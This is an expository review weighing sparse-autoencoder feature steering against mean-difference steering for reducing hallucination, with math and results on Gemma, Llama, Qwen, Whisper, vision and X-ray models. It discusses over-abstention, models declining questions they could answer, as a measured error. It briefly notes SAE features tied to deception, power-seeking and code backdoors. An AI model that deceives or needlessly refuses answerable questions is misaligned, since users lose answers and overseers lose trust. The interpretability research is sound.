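# Whether the auditability of sparse-feature steering justifies weaker hallucination reduction

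## Sparse features, mean-difference vectors and the argument from auditability

Steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and edits its activations, the numbers the network computes between reading a prompt and producing the next word. One use of steering is to make a model give fewer false answers. Researchers find a direction for the edit in two main ways. The first is to take a named feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that re-expresses the model's activations as a short list of items a person can look up. The second is to average the activations over one set of examples and subtract the average over a contrasting set. This gives a mean-difference vector, which is the main kind of dense vector. A dense vector is a steering direction that nobody has described in terms of SAE features.

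The mean-difference vector often steers better than the named feature. According to the argument from auditability, the named feature can still be the right choice because a reviewer can look at it and understand the edit. Auditability here means how well a reviewer can learn from an edit's description what the edit will and will not do.

### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or has no support in the input or in what the model knows. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists flawed sources and outdated knowledge among the causes, but concentrates on questions about things the model never learned, such as the birth date of an invented basketball player. The model can then make up an answer or abstain.

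*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) counts a response as abstention when it gives no substantive answer and instead expresses uncertainty, claims inability, declines, or rejects the entity or premise of the question. Refusing a harmful request is different, because the model may well have the answer and withhold it.

Steering towards abstention turns some wrong answers into non-answers without supplying the missing facts, so it is an improvement only where a non-answer does less harm. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often the case in high-stakes or information-seeking settings, but that ordinary training rewards models for producing answers. The opposite error is over-abstention, where the model declines questions it could have answered. To account for both errors, they report the harmonic mean of success on answerable and unanswerable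 questions, which would be zero for a model that declined everything.

### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of activations for each one, called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the input layer to the output layer, with every block of the network reading the current value and writing to it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, the stream is 2,304 numbers wide and passes through 26 layers (Gemma Team, 2024, *Gemma 2*). Later layers read what earlier layers wrote to the stream, so an edit at a middle layer can affect every layer after it.

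The 2,304 numbers mean little individually. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) works from two hypotheses about why. The first is that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, so any one concept is spread over many coordinates. The second, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

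If both hypotheses hold, a dictionary of directions should make the activations readable, and an SAE is an attempt to learn one. It has two parts. Write h for the residual-stream vector at some layer and token. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature activations, most of them zero:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder then tries to rebuild h from that list:

ĥ = b_dec + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + f_M(h)d_M

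Here M is the size of the dictionary, f_i(h) is how active feature i is, and d_i is the feature's direction, a vector of the same width as the residual stream. The function σ keeps the list sparse. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) use a function called JumpReLU, which leaves a value alone above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below. They train the encoder and decoder together to minimise

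L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features, and λ sets how much the error may increase for each additional feature switched off. Templeton and colleagues penalise the size of the activations instead of the number of active features, and multiply each activation by the length of its direction. Without that multiplication, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

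The Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have between 16,384 and about a million features, each with a direction of length one. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million. In each of their dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the part of the model's state that no feature in the dictionary describes.

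Training produces numbered features without names, so a person or a model has to label them afterwards. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use a common automated check. A language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which held-out texts will activate it. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid model-written labels and match features to the tags that users put on their Stack Exchange posts. Under both procedures, the label describes the texts that activate the feature.

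### Adding, clamping and subtracting means

The simplest sparse edit adds a multiple of one feature's direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αd

Ferrando and colleagues use the decoder formula to justify steering by adding a feature's direction. The reconstruction is a sum of terms f_i d_i, so raising one feature's activation by α adds α times its direction to the reconstruction.

Clamping fixes the feature at a chosen value c, whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split h into the reconstruction ĥ and the error e, replace the activation of feature j by c inside the reconstruction, and put the error back. Every other term cancels, which leaves

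h′ = h + (c − f_j(h))d_j

So clamping also moves the activation along d_j, but the size of the shift depends on the token. The shift is c where the feature was inactive and zero where it was already at c. Plain addition shifts the activation by α at every token, even where the feature was already strong. Keeping the error term also matters, because replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction can introduce reconstruction errors into the edited state. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) points this out and uses the decoder vector directly to avoid it.

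A mean-difference vector needs no dictionary. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods, define it as the average activation over positive examples minus the average over negative ones:

w = mean(H⁺) − mean(H⁻)

They rescale w to length one and apply it the same way as a feature, h′ = h + αw. For hallucination, H⁺ might contain activations from questions the model cannot answer, and H⁻ activations from questions it can.

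The two kinds of direction are closely related. Replace each activation in the two averages by its SAE decomposition, and before rescaling the mean-difference vector becomes

w = Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + … + Δ_M d_M + Δe

where Δ_i is the gap in feature i's average activation between the two sets and Δe is the gap in the average error. Hasanov and colleagues rank candidate features by this same Δ_i, together with a score for how well each feature alone separates the sets. A sparse edit built in their way keeps a few of the directions in the sum and drops all the others, along with whatever the dictionary failed to capture. It also depends on contrasting examples as much as the dense edit does.

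Another advantage of SAEs is that they can find directions nobody thought to look for. In an informal test, Templeton and colleagues took seven features that had steered Claude 3 Sonnet successfully and built a mean-difference vector for each concept from a handful of examples. Two of the vectors worked about as well as the features, and the other five failed to steer usefully. This is weak evidence about which method is stronger in ordinary use, because the researchers tested only features already known to work and, as they acknowledged, dense vectors built from more examples may do as well or better.

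### One edit on Gemma 2 2B

Che and Li steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B with feature 11898 of a layer-15 Gemma Scope dictionary. Ferrando and colleagues had identified it as an entity-recognition feature by comparing entities the model could and could not recall facts about. The prompts were questions of the form "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", but with names the model did not know. Adding the feature's direction at the last token of the name and at every later token in the prompt raised abstention from 33 to 79 per cent of 400 questions. Che and Li also fitted a dense direction at the same layer and token, using the average activations on unknown and known entities. Records of a sparse and a dense edit at this site would look like this.

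| | Sparse edit | Dense edit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 15 | 15 |
| Direction | Feature 11898 | A stored list of 2,304 numbers |
| Label | "Unknown entity" | None from a dictionary; a note of the two example sets |
| Strength | α = 400 | A chosen α |
| Numbers added to each edited activation vector | 2,304 | 2,304 |

The last row is easy to overlook. The edit has a sparse description because it uses a single dictionary unit, feature 11898, but that feature's direction is an ordinary vector with 2,304 entries. The direction has length one, so at α = 400 the edit has length 400. A typical coordinate therefore moves by about 400/√2304, or 8.3. According to Ferrando and colleagues, strengths of 400 to 550 are around twice the length of the residual-stream vector. If the added direction were perpendicular to the original activation, an edit of that size would rotate the vector by about 63 degrees.

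The description is short because the number 11898 refers to one column of a published file, and even the smallest Gemma Scope decoder for this model holds 16,384 × 2,304 numbers, nearly 38 million. The edit also affects other features. At most 2,304 directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so the features in a larger dictionary must overlap. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), adding α times one feature's direction shifts another feature's part of the reconstruction by roughly α times the cosine similarity of the two directions. At α = 400, a feature with a similarity of 0.1 shifts by about 40.

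The recorded strength also needs careful interpretation, because the encoder and the decoder use different weights. For feature 11898, Che and Li had to add about 3.5 units along the direction to raise the encoder's reading, before the threshold, by one, so adding 400 should raise that reading by only about 115. Templeton and colleagues instead measure strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. A reviewer can therefore learn little from a bare "400" or "5" without knowing the unit and the feature's natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs when nobody edits it. Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results usually required values outside the range they had observed.

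The record of a sparse edit can also grow as the edit uses more features. For the text model Qwen3.5-2B, Hasanov and colleagues raise three features associated with abstaining, lower three associated with answering, and scale the whole edit by a gate that depends on the input. A person could still read that record in a minute. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested existing methods on Gemma 2 2B with between 100 and 1,500 features in a single edit. Listing 1,500 features and their weights takes 3,000 numbers, more than the 2,304 in the vector they describe.

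### Three things called auditing

People who call sparse steering auditable may mean any of three activities, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Reading the edit tells a reviewer which feature the operator steered, at which layer, on which tokens and how strongly. The reviewer can then check that this record matches the running system. The same check works for a dense vector, number by number, but the vector has no label to read.

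Predicting the edit means working out from its description how the model's answers will change, including answers on subjects the operator didn't consider. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a study of features related to social bias, raises the open question of whether researchers can predict the effects of steering a feature from the contexts in which it fires, or whether the effects are broader. A label based on those contexts is a hypothesis that needs a steering experiment to confirm it.

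Inspecting the model means searching the whole network for hidden problems. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code. They warned against reading much into the existence of such features, since representing lies is different from lying, and said their set of features was incomplete. Inspection has little to do with the choice of steering method, because a developer could search a model with an SAE and then steer it with a mean-difference vector, or not steer it at all.

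The argument from auditability works only if knowing which direction the operator added helps a reviewer predict its effects. A reviewer who knows the exact direction but can't predict what it will do has learned very little that bears on safety.

### The argument in six premises

Researchers originally hoped for more from sparse features than this argument claims. Lieberum and colleagues listed detecting and fixing hallucinations among the applications that SAEs might one day make possible, and Wang and colleagues observe that much work on SAE steering assumes that interpretable features are naturally good ones to steer with. The argument from auditability drops that assumption. It has six premises, which support the readable method on other grounds even though that method may be the weaker one.

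1. Sparse steering reduces hallucination less than dense steering does.
2. A reviewer can learn from a feature's label what the edit does.
3. A reviewer can foresee the side effects, meaning any changes in behaviour or in other features that the operator did not intend.
4. This knowledge strengthens a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.
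5. A dense vector cannot offer the same.
6. The gain outweighs the extra false answers.

Premise 1 is that steering with SAE features reduces hallucination less than steering with mean-difference vectors. On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, mean-difference vectors averaged 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, and SAE features averaged 0.165. But that benchmark measures how well a method works a given concept into a piece of text, so the difference in false answers has to be measured separately. If SAE features turned out to produce no more false answers, a developer could use the readable edit without having to justify a loss.

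One of premises 2 and 3 can be true when the other is false. Suppose a feature is labelled "unknown entity", and steering with it makes the model abstain more but also makes it worse at arithmetic. The label accurately describes the intended effect but gives no information about the effect on arithmetic. A safety case needs evidence about both intended effects and side effects, because a reviewer has to judge the steered system as a whole.

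Premise 5 compares the two methods. With either one, a developer can run the same behavioural tests, counting false answers and needless refusals and checking that the model's other abilities survive. The feature's label therefore has to contribute something beyond what these tests establish. Premise 6 requires weighing two different kinds of thing, a reviewer's better understanding and the number of people given false answers. The balance could differ between a medical assistant and a trivia game.

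The following sections test these premises in turn, starting with the size of the loss.

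## How well each method reduces hallucination

A fair test of premise 1 would apply a sparse edit and a dense edit to the same model, ask both versions the same questions, and count the false answers that remain and the correct answers that each edit removes. Few studies do all of this. Some compare a feature only with random features. Others count something only loosely related to false answers, so a percentage means little unless readers know what the researchers counted as a hallucination.

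### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

Much of the later work starts from experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, who first tested which entities Gemma 2 could recall facts about. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and asked the model for facts about each one. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

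They then recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's score for unknown entities was the share of unknown entities that activated it, minus the share of known entities that did. They judged each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types, to avoid features that picked up only one type, such as unfamiliar song titles. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. The best general features were in the middle layers.

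The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but the steering experiments used the chat version, which Google had trained to refuse some questions. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100 per cent for every type of entity. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals. In one example, it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player whom the unsteered model had refused to discuss.

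Ferrando and colleagues also altered the weights so that no part of the network could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model relies on this direction even without steering. The steering effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

They also found that certain attention heads in the later layers, including one at layer 18 and one at layer 20, carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Steering with the unknown-entity feature weakened the attention these heads gave to the name, even when the model knew the entity. Steering therefore seems to work partly by blocking recall, and it can make the model decline even a question about a famous basketball player.

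The refusal rate of almost 100 per cent shows that the feature is powerful, but not that it is selective. Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases about lacking information, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Che and Li's later experiment used 400 questions and a broader definition of abstention, and reached 79 per cent. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength, but they didn't try a dense vector, so their results don't show whether a mean-difference vector would have done better.

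### Features that detect but do not steer

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search for entity features on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model roughly ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. Vicentino first measured how well detectors could tell known entities from unknown ones, using AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single feature scored 0.814, a detector based on the mean-difference vector scored 0.859, and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, scored 0.887.

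The 95 per cent confidence interval for the feature ran from 0.731 to 0.898, and Vicentino concludes that the feature and the linear probe are statistically indistinguishable. On this evidence, a readable feature may detect unknown entities almost as well as a linear probe, although the interval is wide enough that the feature could be several points worse.

Steering went much worse. Adjusting the single best feature had no effect on whether the model refused at the right times. Vicentino then switched off 200 features together, about 0.3 per cent of the dictionary, and Claude's grading of the answers showed that this increased fabrication. On entities the model was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62 to 77 per cent and correct answers fell from 8 per cent to zero. Without the grading, many researchers would have taken the edit as a success, because its effect was four to eight standard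 deviations beyond that of switching off random sets of 200 features.

Before the edit, right and wrong answers together made up 70 per cent of the total, leaving 30 per cent for refusals and other non-answers. After the edit, non-answers fell to 23 per cent. The 15-point rise in wrong answers therefore matches a drop of 8 points in correct answers and 7 points in non-answers.

However, the model's accuracy before the edit was oddly low, at only 8 per cent on questions about entities it knows. Either the questions were unusually hard or the model failed for some other reason, such as the answer format or the grading. The experiment is good evidence that a statistically strong effect can be harmful, but because the model had few correct answers to lose, it can't show how much damage the same edit would do to a model that was answering well. Vicentino tested the dense directions only as detectors,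 so a mean-difference edit might have failed in the same way.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) steered with both kinds of direction. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" and counted an answer as a hallucination when the model invented a fact instead of refusing. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe on the model's activations separated invented entities from real ones with no ranking errors. One SAE feature at layer 22 fired on 88 per cent of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

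The feature was very clean, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change the number of refusals, and the model gave two fewer correct answers about real entities. The mean-difference vector separated the two groups perfectly but steered even worse. Adding it reduced refusals and increased fabrication.

The SAE feature may have failed partly because it is at layer 22. The attention heads that Ferrando and colleagues identified at layers 18 and 20 have already moved facts about the entity by then. Feature 11898, which did raise abstention in Che and Li's experiment, is at layer 15, before those heads. If unknown-entity features work by blocking recall, an edit at layer 22 comes too late, and the null result would reflect this feature's layer more than a limitation of sparse features in general.

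Galeone and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for both failures. They built a refusal direction from the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token the model can produce. They averaged the rows for tokens such as "No" and "cannot", then subtracted the average for tokens such as "The" and "Yes". The cosine similarity between this direction and the mean-difference vector was −0.06, so the vector that detected invented entities was almost perpendicular to the one that favoured refusing. For comparison, unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

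They then built a detection direction from the output matrix too, contrasting cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 cut fabrication on 100 invented entities from about 70 to about 40 per cent, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. Next they rotated it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

d_rot = cos 15° · d_det + sin 15° · d_ref⊥ ≈ 0.97 d_det + 0.26 d_ref⊥

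Here d_det is the detection direction and d_ref⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it. The rotated direction raised refusals from 40 to 73 per cent on 30 new questions about obviously invented entities, and from 13 to 60 per cent on another 30 about plausible-sounding ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The edit caused one false refusal on 55 questions about real entities.

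This is a large reduction with a small downside, and the vector that produced it is dense, meaning it has no description in SAE features. However, the vector is a rotated direction, not a difference between average activations, and there is little evidence that the rotation helped. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction gave 85 per cent refusals and the rotated one 90 per cent, a difference of one question. The test on held-out questions compared the rotated direction only with no steering. The same intervention had little effect on Gemma 2 9B.

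Some attempts to find a steering direction through sparsity have worked. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder used sparse projections to extract directions linked to making up facts about unknown entities, and report that steering with them changed the model's behaviour with little disruption. But on Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the good and bad dense directions was larger than the gap between the SAE feature and the mean-difference vector. Premise 1 is about two families of methods, and a developer would want to compare the best available method from each.

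### Making Llama hallucinate more

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison on Llama 3 8B in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*. They tried to make the model hallucinate, so a higher hallucination score means more false answers and therefore stronger steering.

The dense method was contrastive activation addition, a common form of the mean-difference vector. The researchers paired each of 50 multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed the target behaviour and one that did not, then averaged the differences in activation between the two answers. They tested the edits on 50 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o-mini marked each response as accurate or false. They also tested an existing method that steers only with selected SAE features, and their own method, SAE-RSV, which uses SAE features to revise the dense vector.

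| Edit to Llama 3 8B | False answers | Out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1 |
| SAE features alone | 6% | 3 |
| Mean-difference vector | 10% | 5 |
| Mean-difference vector revised with SAE features (SAE-RSV) | 18% | 9 |

The edit built only from SAE features reduced hallucination less than the mean-difference vector, as premise 1 predicts, but by only two answers. The other four behaviours add a little support, since the SAE-only edit trailed on sycophancy, by 4 to 20 per cent, and on two others, and tied on the last. SAE-RSV beat the plain mean-difference vector on hallucination by only four answers, which could easily be chance, although it led on all five behaviours.

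SAE-RSV shows one way that labels can be useful without making the whole edit readable. Its designers start with the mean-difference vector v and list the features that were more active, on average, in the positive examples. GPT-4o-mini reads each feature's label and decides whether it has anything to do with the target behaviour. For hallucination it rejected 88 features and kept 2. The rejected features had labels such as "punctuation marks and formatting symbols". The method then searches the rest of the dictionary for features with labels close to those of the relevant ones, and for hallucination it added 16. The final vector was

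v′ = 3v − 6v_noise + 6v_useful

where v_noise is a weighted average of the rejected directions and v_useful is the average of the added ones. A reviewer could read the labels behind the last two terms. But the edit still contains three times the original dense vector, including whatever the dictionary failed to capture. So SAE-RSV is evidence that named features can improve a dense edit, and it can't be used to argue that a purely sparse edit performs as well.

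The experiment also could not measure a reduction, since the unsteered model gave only one false answer. Subtracting the same vectors from a model that hallucinates often might help, but that assumes subtracting them reduces hallucination as well as adding them induces it. The induced errors could also be modest. In one example that the paper presents as a success, the steered model still correctly rejected the idea that Spain had founded a settlement in Neverland, but gave a false date for the real settlement on Hispaniola.

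Other work on dense steering targets the behaviour developers want. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are mean-difference vectors for character traits, including a tendency to make up facts, and steering against such a vector is meant to suppress the trait. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, by Yang, Qiu and colleagues, presents a way to train the benefits of contrastive steering into the model, so that nobody has to monitor and edit its activations at run time. If that approach became standard, reviewers would have no separate edit to inspect, so it would matter much less whether steering edits are labelled.

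### Speech recognition, where sparse steering did better

Sparse steering shows its clearest advantage in Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which sometimes produces fluent sentences from recordings that contain only noise. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of steering on 26,963 test recordings of non-speech sounds.

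Whisper has a built-in filter for non-speech recordings. It discards a transcript if the probability it computes that the recording contains no speech is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the words in the transcript is below −1.0. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a non-speech recording got past this filter.

To check that the steered model could still transcribe real speech, they measured its word error rate in English and its character error rate in Chinese. Each rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words or characters as a percentage of the correct transcript's length, so it can exceed 100%. The table gives English results for the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of English read aloud, and Chinese results for FLEURS, a multilingual speech collection.

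| Model and edit | Hallucination rate (%) | English word errors (%) | Chinese character errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unsteered | 72.63 | 3.50 | 21.96 |
| Small, mean difference at layer 9 | 62.78 | 3.83 | 24.81 |
| Small, mean difference at layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.60 | 4.98 | 62.38 |
| Small, SAE at layer 11 | 38.07 | 4.12 | 33.57 |
| Small, SAE at layer 12 | 14.11 | 4.45 | 79.01 |
| Large-v3, unsteered | 86.88 | 2.11 | 9.29 |
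| Large-v3, mean difference at layer 32 | 82.37 | 4.11 | 5.62 |
| Large-v3, SAE at layer 32 | 29.03 | 2.38 | 42.87 |
| Large-v3, SAE at layers 26 and 32 | 27.33 | 3.70 | 59.92 |

On the small model, the SAE edit at layer 11 and the mean-difference edit at three layers left similar hallucination rates, 38 and 41 per cent respectively, but the SAE edit did less damage to transcription in both languages. Its advantage therefore did not come only from stronger steering. In English, even the SAE edit at layer 12 added only about one percentage point of errors on clean recordings.

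The Chinese results are much worse. At layer 12, the SAE edit that cut hallucinations to 14 per cent also raised character errors from 22 to 79 per cent. The researchers think the likely cause is that the SAE's training data included no Chinese speech. They replaced the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and did not add the reconstruction error back, so both that error and the steering affected the model. Passing activations through the SAE without steering raised the small model's Chinese error rate to an average of 30 per cent across layers.

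How the features were chosen matters more to the auditability argument than these drawbacks do. Aparin, Popov and colleagues trained a logistic-regression classifier to predict hallucinations from all 6,144 features of the small model's SAE. They then steered the 25 features with the largest weights, moving each one up or down according to the sign of its weight. For the large model, they steered 10. They did not choose any feature because of its label or check what the chosen features represented. The result shows that a sparse edit can beat a mean-difference vector, but they achieved this without using the labels that are supposed to make such an edit auditable. Someone could label the 25 features afterwards, but the labels might not make sense as a group.

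The choice of dense edit also affects the comparison. The sparse edit used a classifier trained to separate hallucinations from other outputs, while the dense edit used a plain difference of averages. The researchers also trained a classifier on Whisper's raw activations but used it only for detection. Its weights form a dense direction based on the same kind of supervision as the sparse edit. Because they didn't test steering along that direction, it is hard to know how much of the gain came from sparsity and how much from choosing features with a classifier.

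The hallucination measure depends on Whisper's own filter. Steering changes the activations from which Whisper computes the two filter values, so a recording can stop counting as a hallucination without anyone reading its transcript. For example, steering the small model at layer 1 cut the hallucination rate to 0.89 per cent but raised English word errors to 124 per cent. The edit had ruined the model's transcription, yet it would have ranked first on hallucination rate alone. The low English error rates show that this did not happen at layer 12. Filtering a transcript is also useful to the user, because Whisper outputs nothing instead of an invented sentence, much as a chatbot might abstain.

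Some of the same researchers had found this ordering earlier. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) steered Whisper small with 100 features chosen by a classifier. They counted how often the model treated non-speech as speech, this time using only the no-speech probability with a threshold of 0.5.

| Edit to Whisper small | MUSAN (%) | FSD50K (%) | WHAM (%) | English word errors (%) |
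|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE inserted, no steering | 33 | 26 | 51 | 5.2 |
| Mean-difference vector | 20 | 15 | 32 | 5.3 |
| SAE, strength 1 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 5.5 |
| SAE, strength 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 98.4 |

The first three columns are collections of noise and other sounds. At moderate strength, the sparse edit had fewer false detections than the dense one on all three, with 0.2 points more word errors. At triple strength, it almost eliminated false detections but made the transcripts of real speech useless. The main comparison tests the dense edit at only one strength, so a stronger one might have closed some of the gap. The two Whisper studies share a model, several authors and a way of picking features, so they are weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

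### Image captions and X-ray reports

Vision-language models, which generate text about images, can hallucinate by mentioning things that are not in the picture. Hua, He and colleagues (2025) adapted Ferrando and colleagues' approach to this problem in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*. They collected activations from LLaVA-NeXT-8b as it named objects in captions, and sorted them by whether each object was in the image. They selected one feature that fired more often on invented objects and one that fired more often on real ones. During generation, they added the direction for real objects at the image tokens and subtracted the direction for invented objects at the tokens the model had already written.

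They measured the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object, averaged over five runs of 500 images.

| Model | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8b | 29.60 | 25.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 49.44 | 41.08 |
| InstructBLIP-7b | 45.44 | 38.52 |

These are reductions of about one sixth. The gains mostly disappeared on POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in the image. The combined accuracy score rose by about half a point on the two LLaVA models and fell slightly on InstructBLIP. GPT-4o also graded the models' answers to a small set of varied questions on a 10-point scale. Steering lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy score from 5.33 to 4.72. It left LLaVA-NeXT about as accurate as before but made its answers less detailed.

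The competing methods in these tests all changed how the model picks its next word, and none used a mean-difference vector. The only SAE came from layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT, but the researchers applied its directions at layer 16 of that model, layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5 and layer 8 of InstructBLIP. A description of what activates a feature at the original layer may not hold at another layer, let alone in another model, so in practice these edits were close to dense vectors that happened to come from an SAE's dictionary.

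In medicine, how well a method appears to reduce hallucination depends on how hallucination is defined. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered three models that write chest X-ray reports. They shortlisted the features whose average activation differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. Then they switched off each shortlisted feature in turn and counted the change in errors. In the final edit, they set the harmful features to zero and doubled the helpful ones at four layers.

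All three models improved on GREEN, the main quality score. RadVLM's score on 3,314 test images rose from 27.7 to 28.8 per cent, but its individual error counts look less encouraging.

| Error in RadVLM's reports | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding reported but not present | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Finding present but not reported | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
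| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| All significant errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The score improved because GREEN gives more weight to a recovered finding than to a false one. But a finding with no support in the image is a hallucination in the usual sense, and the edit increased those by 21 per cent. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards more complete reports, with some repetition of standard phrases. That could suit a hospital worried about missed disease, but the method did not reduce hallucination on this test. On a second set of X-rays, total errors did fall, by 713. Missed findings fell by 850, so the other errors rose by a net 137.

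Testing the features one at a time showed why this trade-off is hard to avoid. At layer 16, 80 of the 500 shortlisted features each reduced false findings but increased missed ones when switched off. A single direction labelled "hallucination" would hide that conflict, and the researchers argue that no such direction exists in these models. They leave comparing their edit with a dense one to future work.

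### How large the deficit is

Four of these studies steered the same model with both SAE features and a mean-difference vector, and their results differ on which is better. On Llama 3 8B, the SAE-only edit induced hallucinations in two fewer answers out of 50 (4 percentage points) than the mean-difference vector did. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE feature had no effect, while the mean-difference vector made results worse. In the larger Whisper study, the hallucination rate was lower with the best single-layer SAE edit than with the best single-layer mean-difference edit, by 49 points on the small model and 53 points on large-v3. In *AudioSAE*, the SAE edit did better by 6 to 18 points.

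These numbers shouldn't be averaged, because they measure different things: induced falsehoods, refusals, and recordings that pass a speech filter. Neither the four studies nor AxBench compares both methods on how many false answers a text model stops giving while it keeps giving correct ones. Premise 1 is therefore unproven as a general claim about hallucination, and the available results for Whisper contradict it.

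The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that steering a single sparse feature reduces hallucination less than dense steering does. Steering one feature produced a large rise in abstention at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, but no useful change at layer 22 or in Qwen3.6-27B. The best dense direction on Gemma 2 2B raised refusals by 33 to 47 points with almost no false refusals. The sparse edits that beat dense ones used between 10 and 100 features, which a classifier had picked without regard to their labels. A developer who insists on one clearly named feature may well lose some performance. Using a longer list of unlabelled features may avoid that loss, but leave the developer with much less to show a reviewer.

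## Whether interpretable features must steer less well

For any model and any dictionary, the best possible dense vector steers at least as well as the best single named feature, because a dense vector can point in any direction in the residual stream, including along any feature's direction. This does not determine how large the gap is. A mean-difference vector is also only one kind of dense vector, and a well-chosen feature may still beat it.

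The limit weakens as an edit uses more features. In Gemma 2 2B, a weighted sum of 2,304 features can equal any vector if their directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A sparse edit of that length need not perform worse than the dense vector, but its description would be at least as long. The practical question is how much performance drops when the list of features is short, and most of the disagreement among researchers is about how to choose the list.

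### What AxBench measured

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. For each concept, a steered model answers ordinary instructions. A second model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept appears (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I) and whether the text is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

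score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same ratings, steered Gemma 2 9B with a feature for alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This response got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a feature for China, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but zero for the instruction, so its overall score was zero.

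These are some of Wu and colleagues' average scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Concepts from layer 20 | Concepts from layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |

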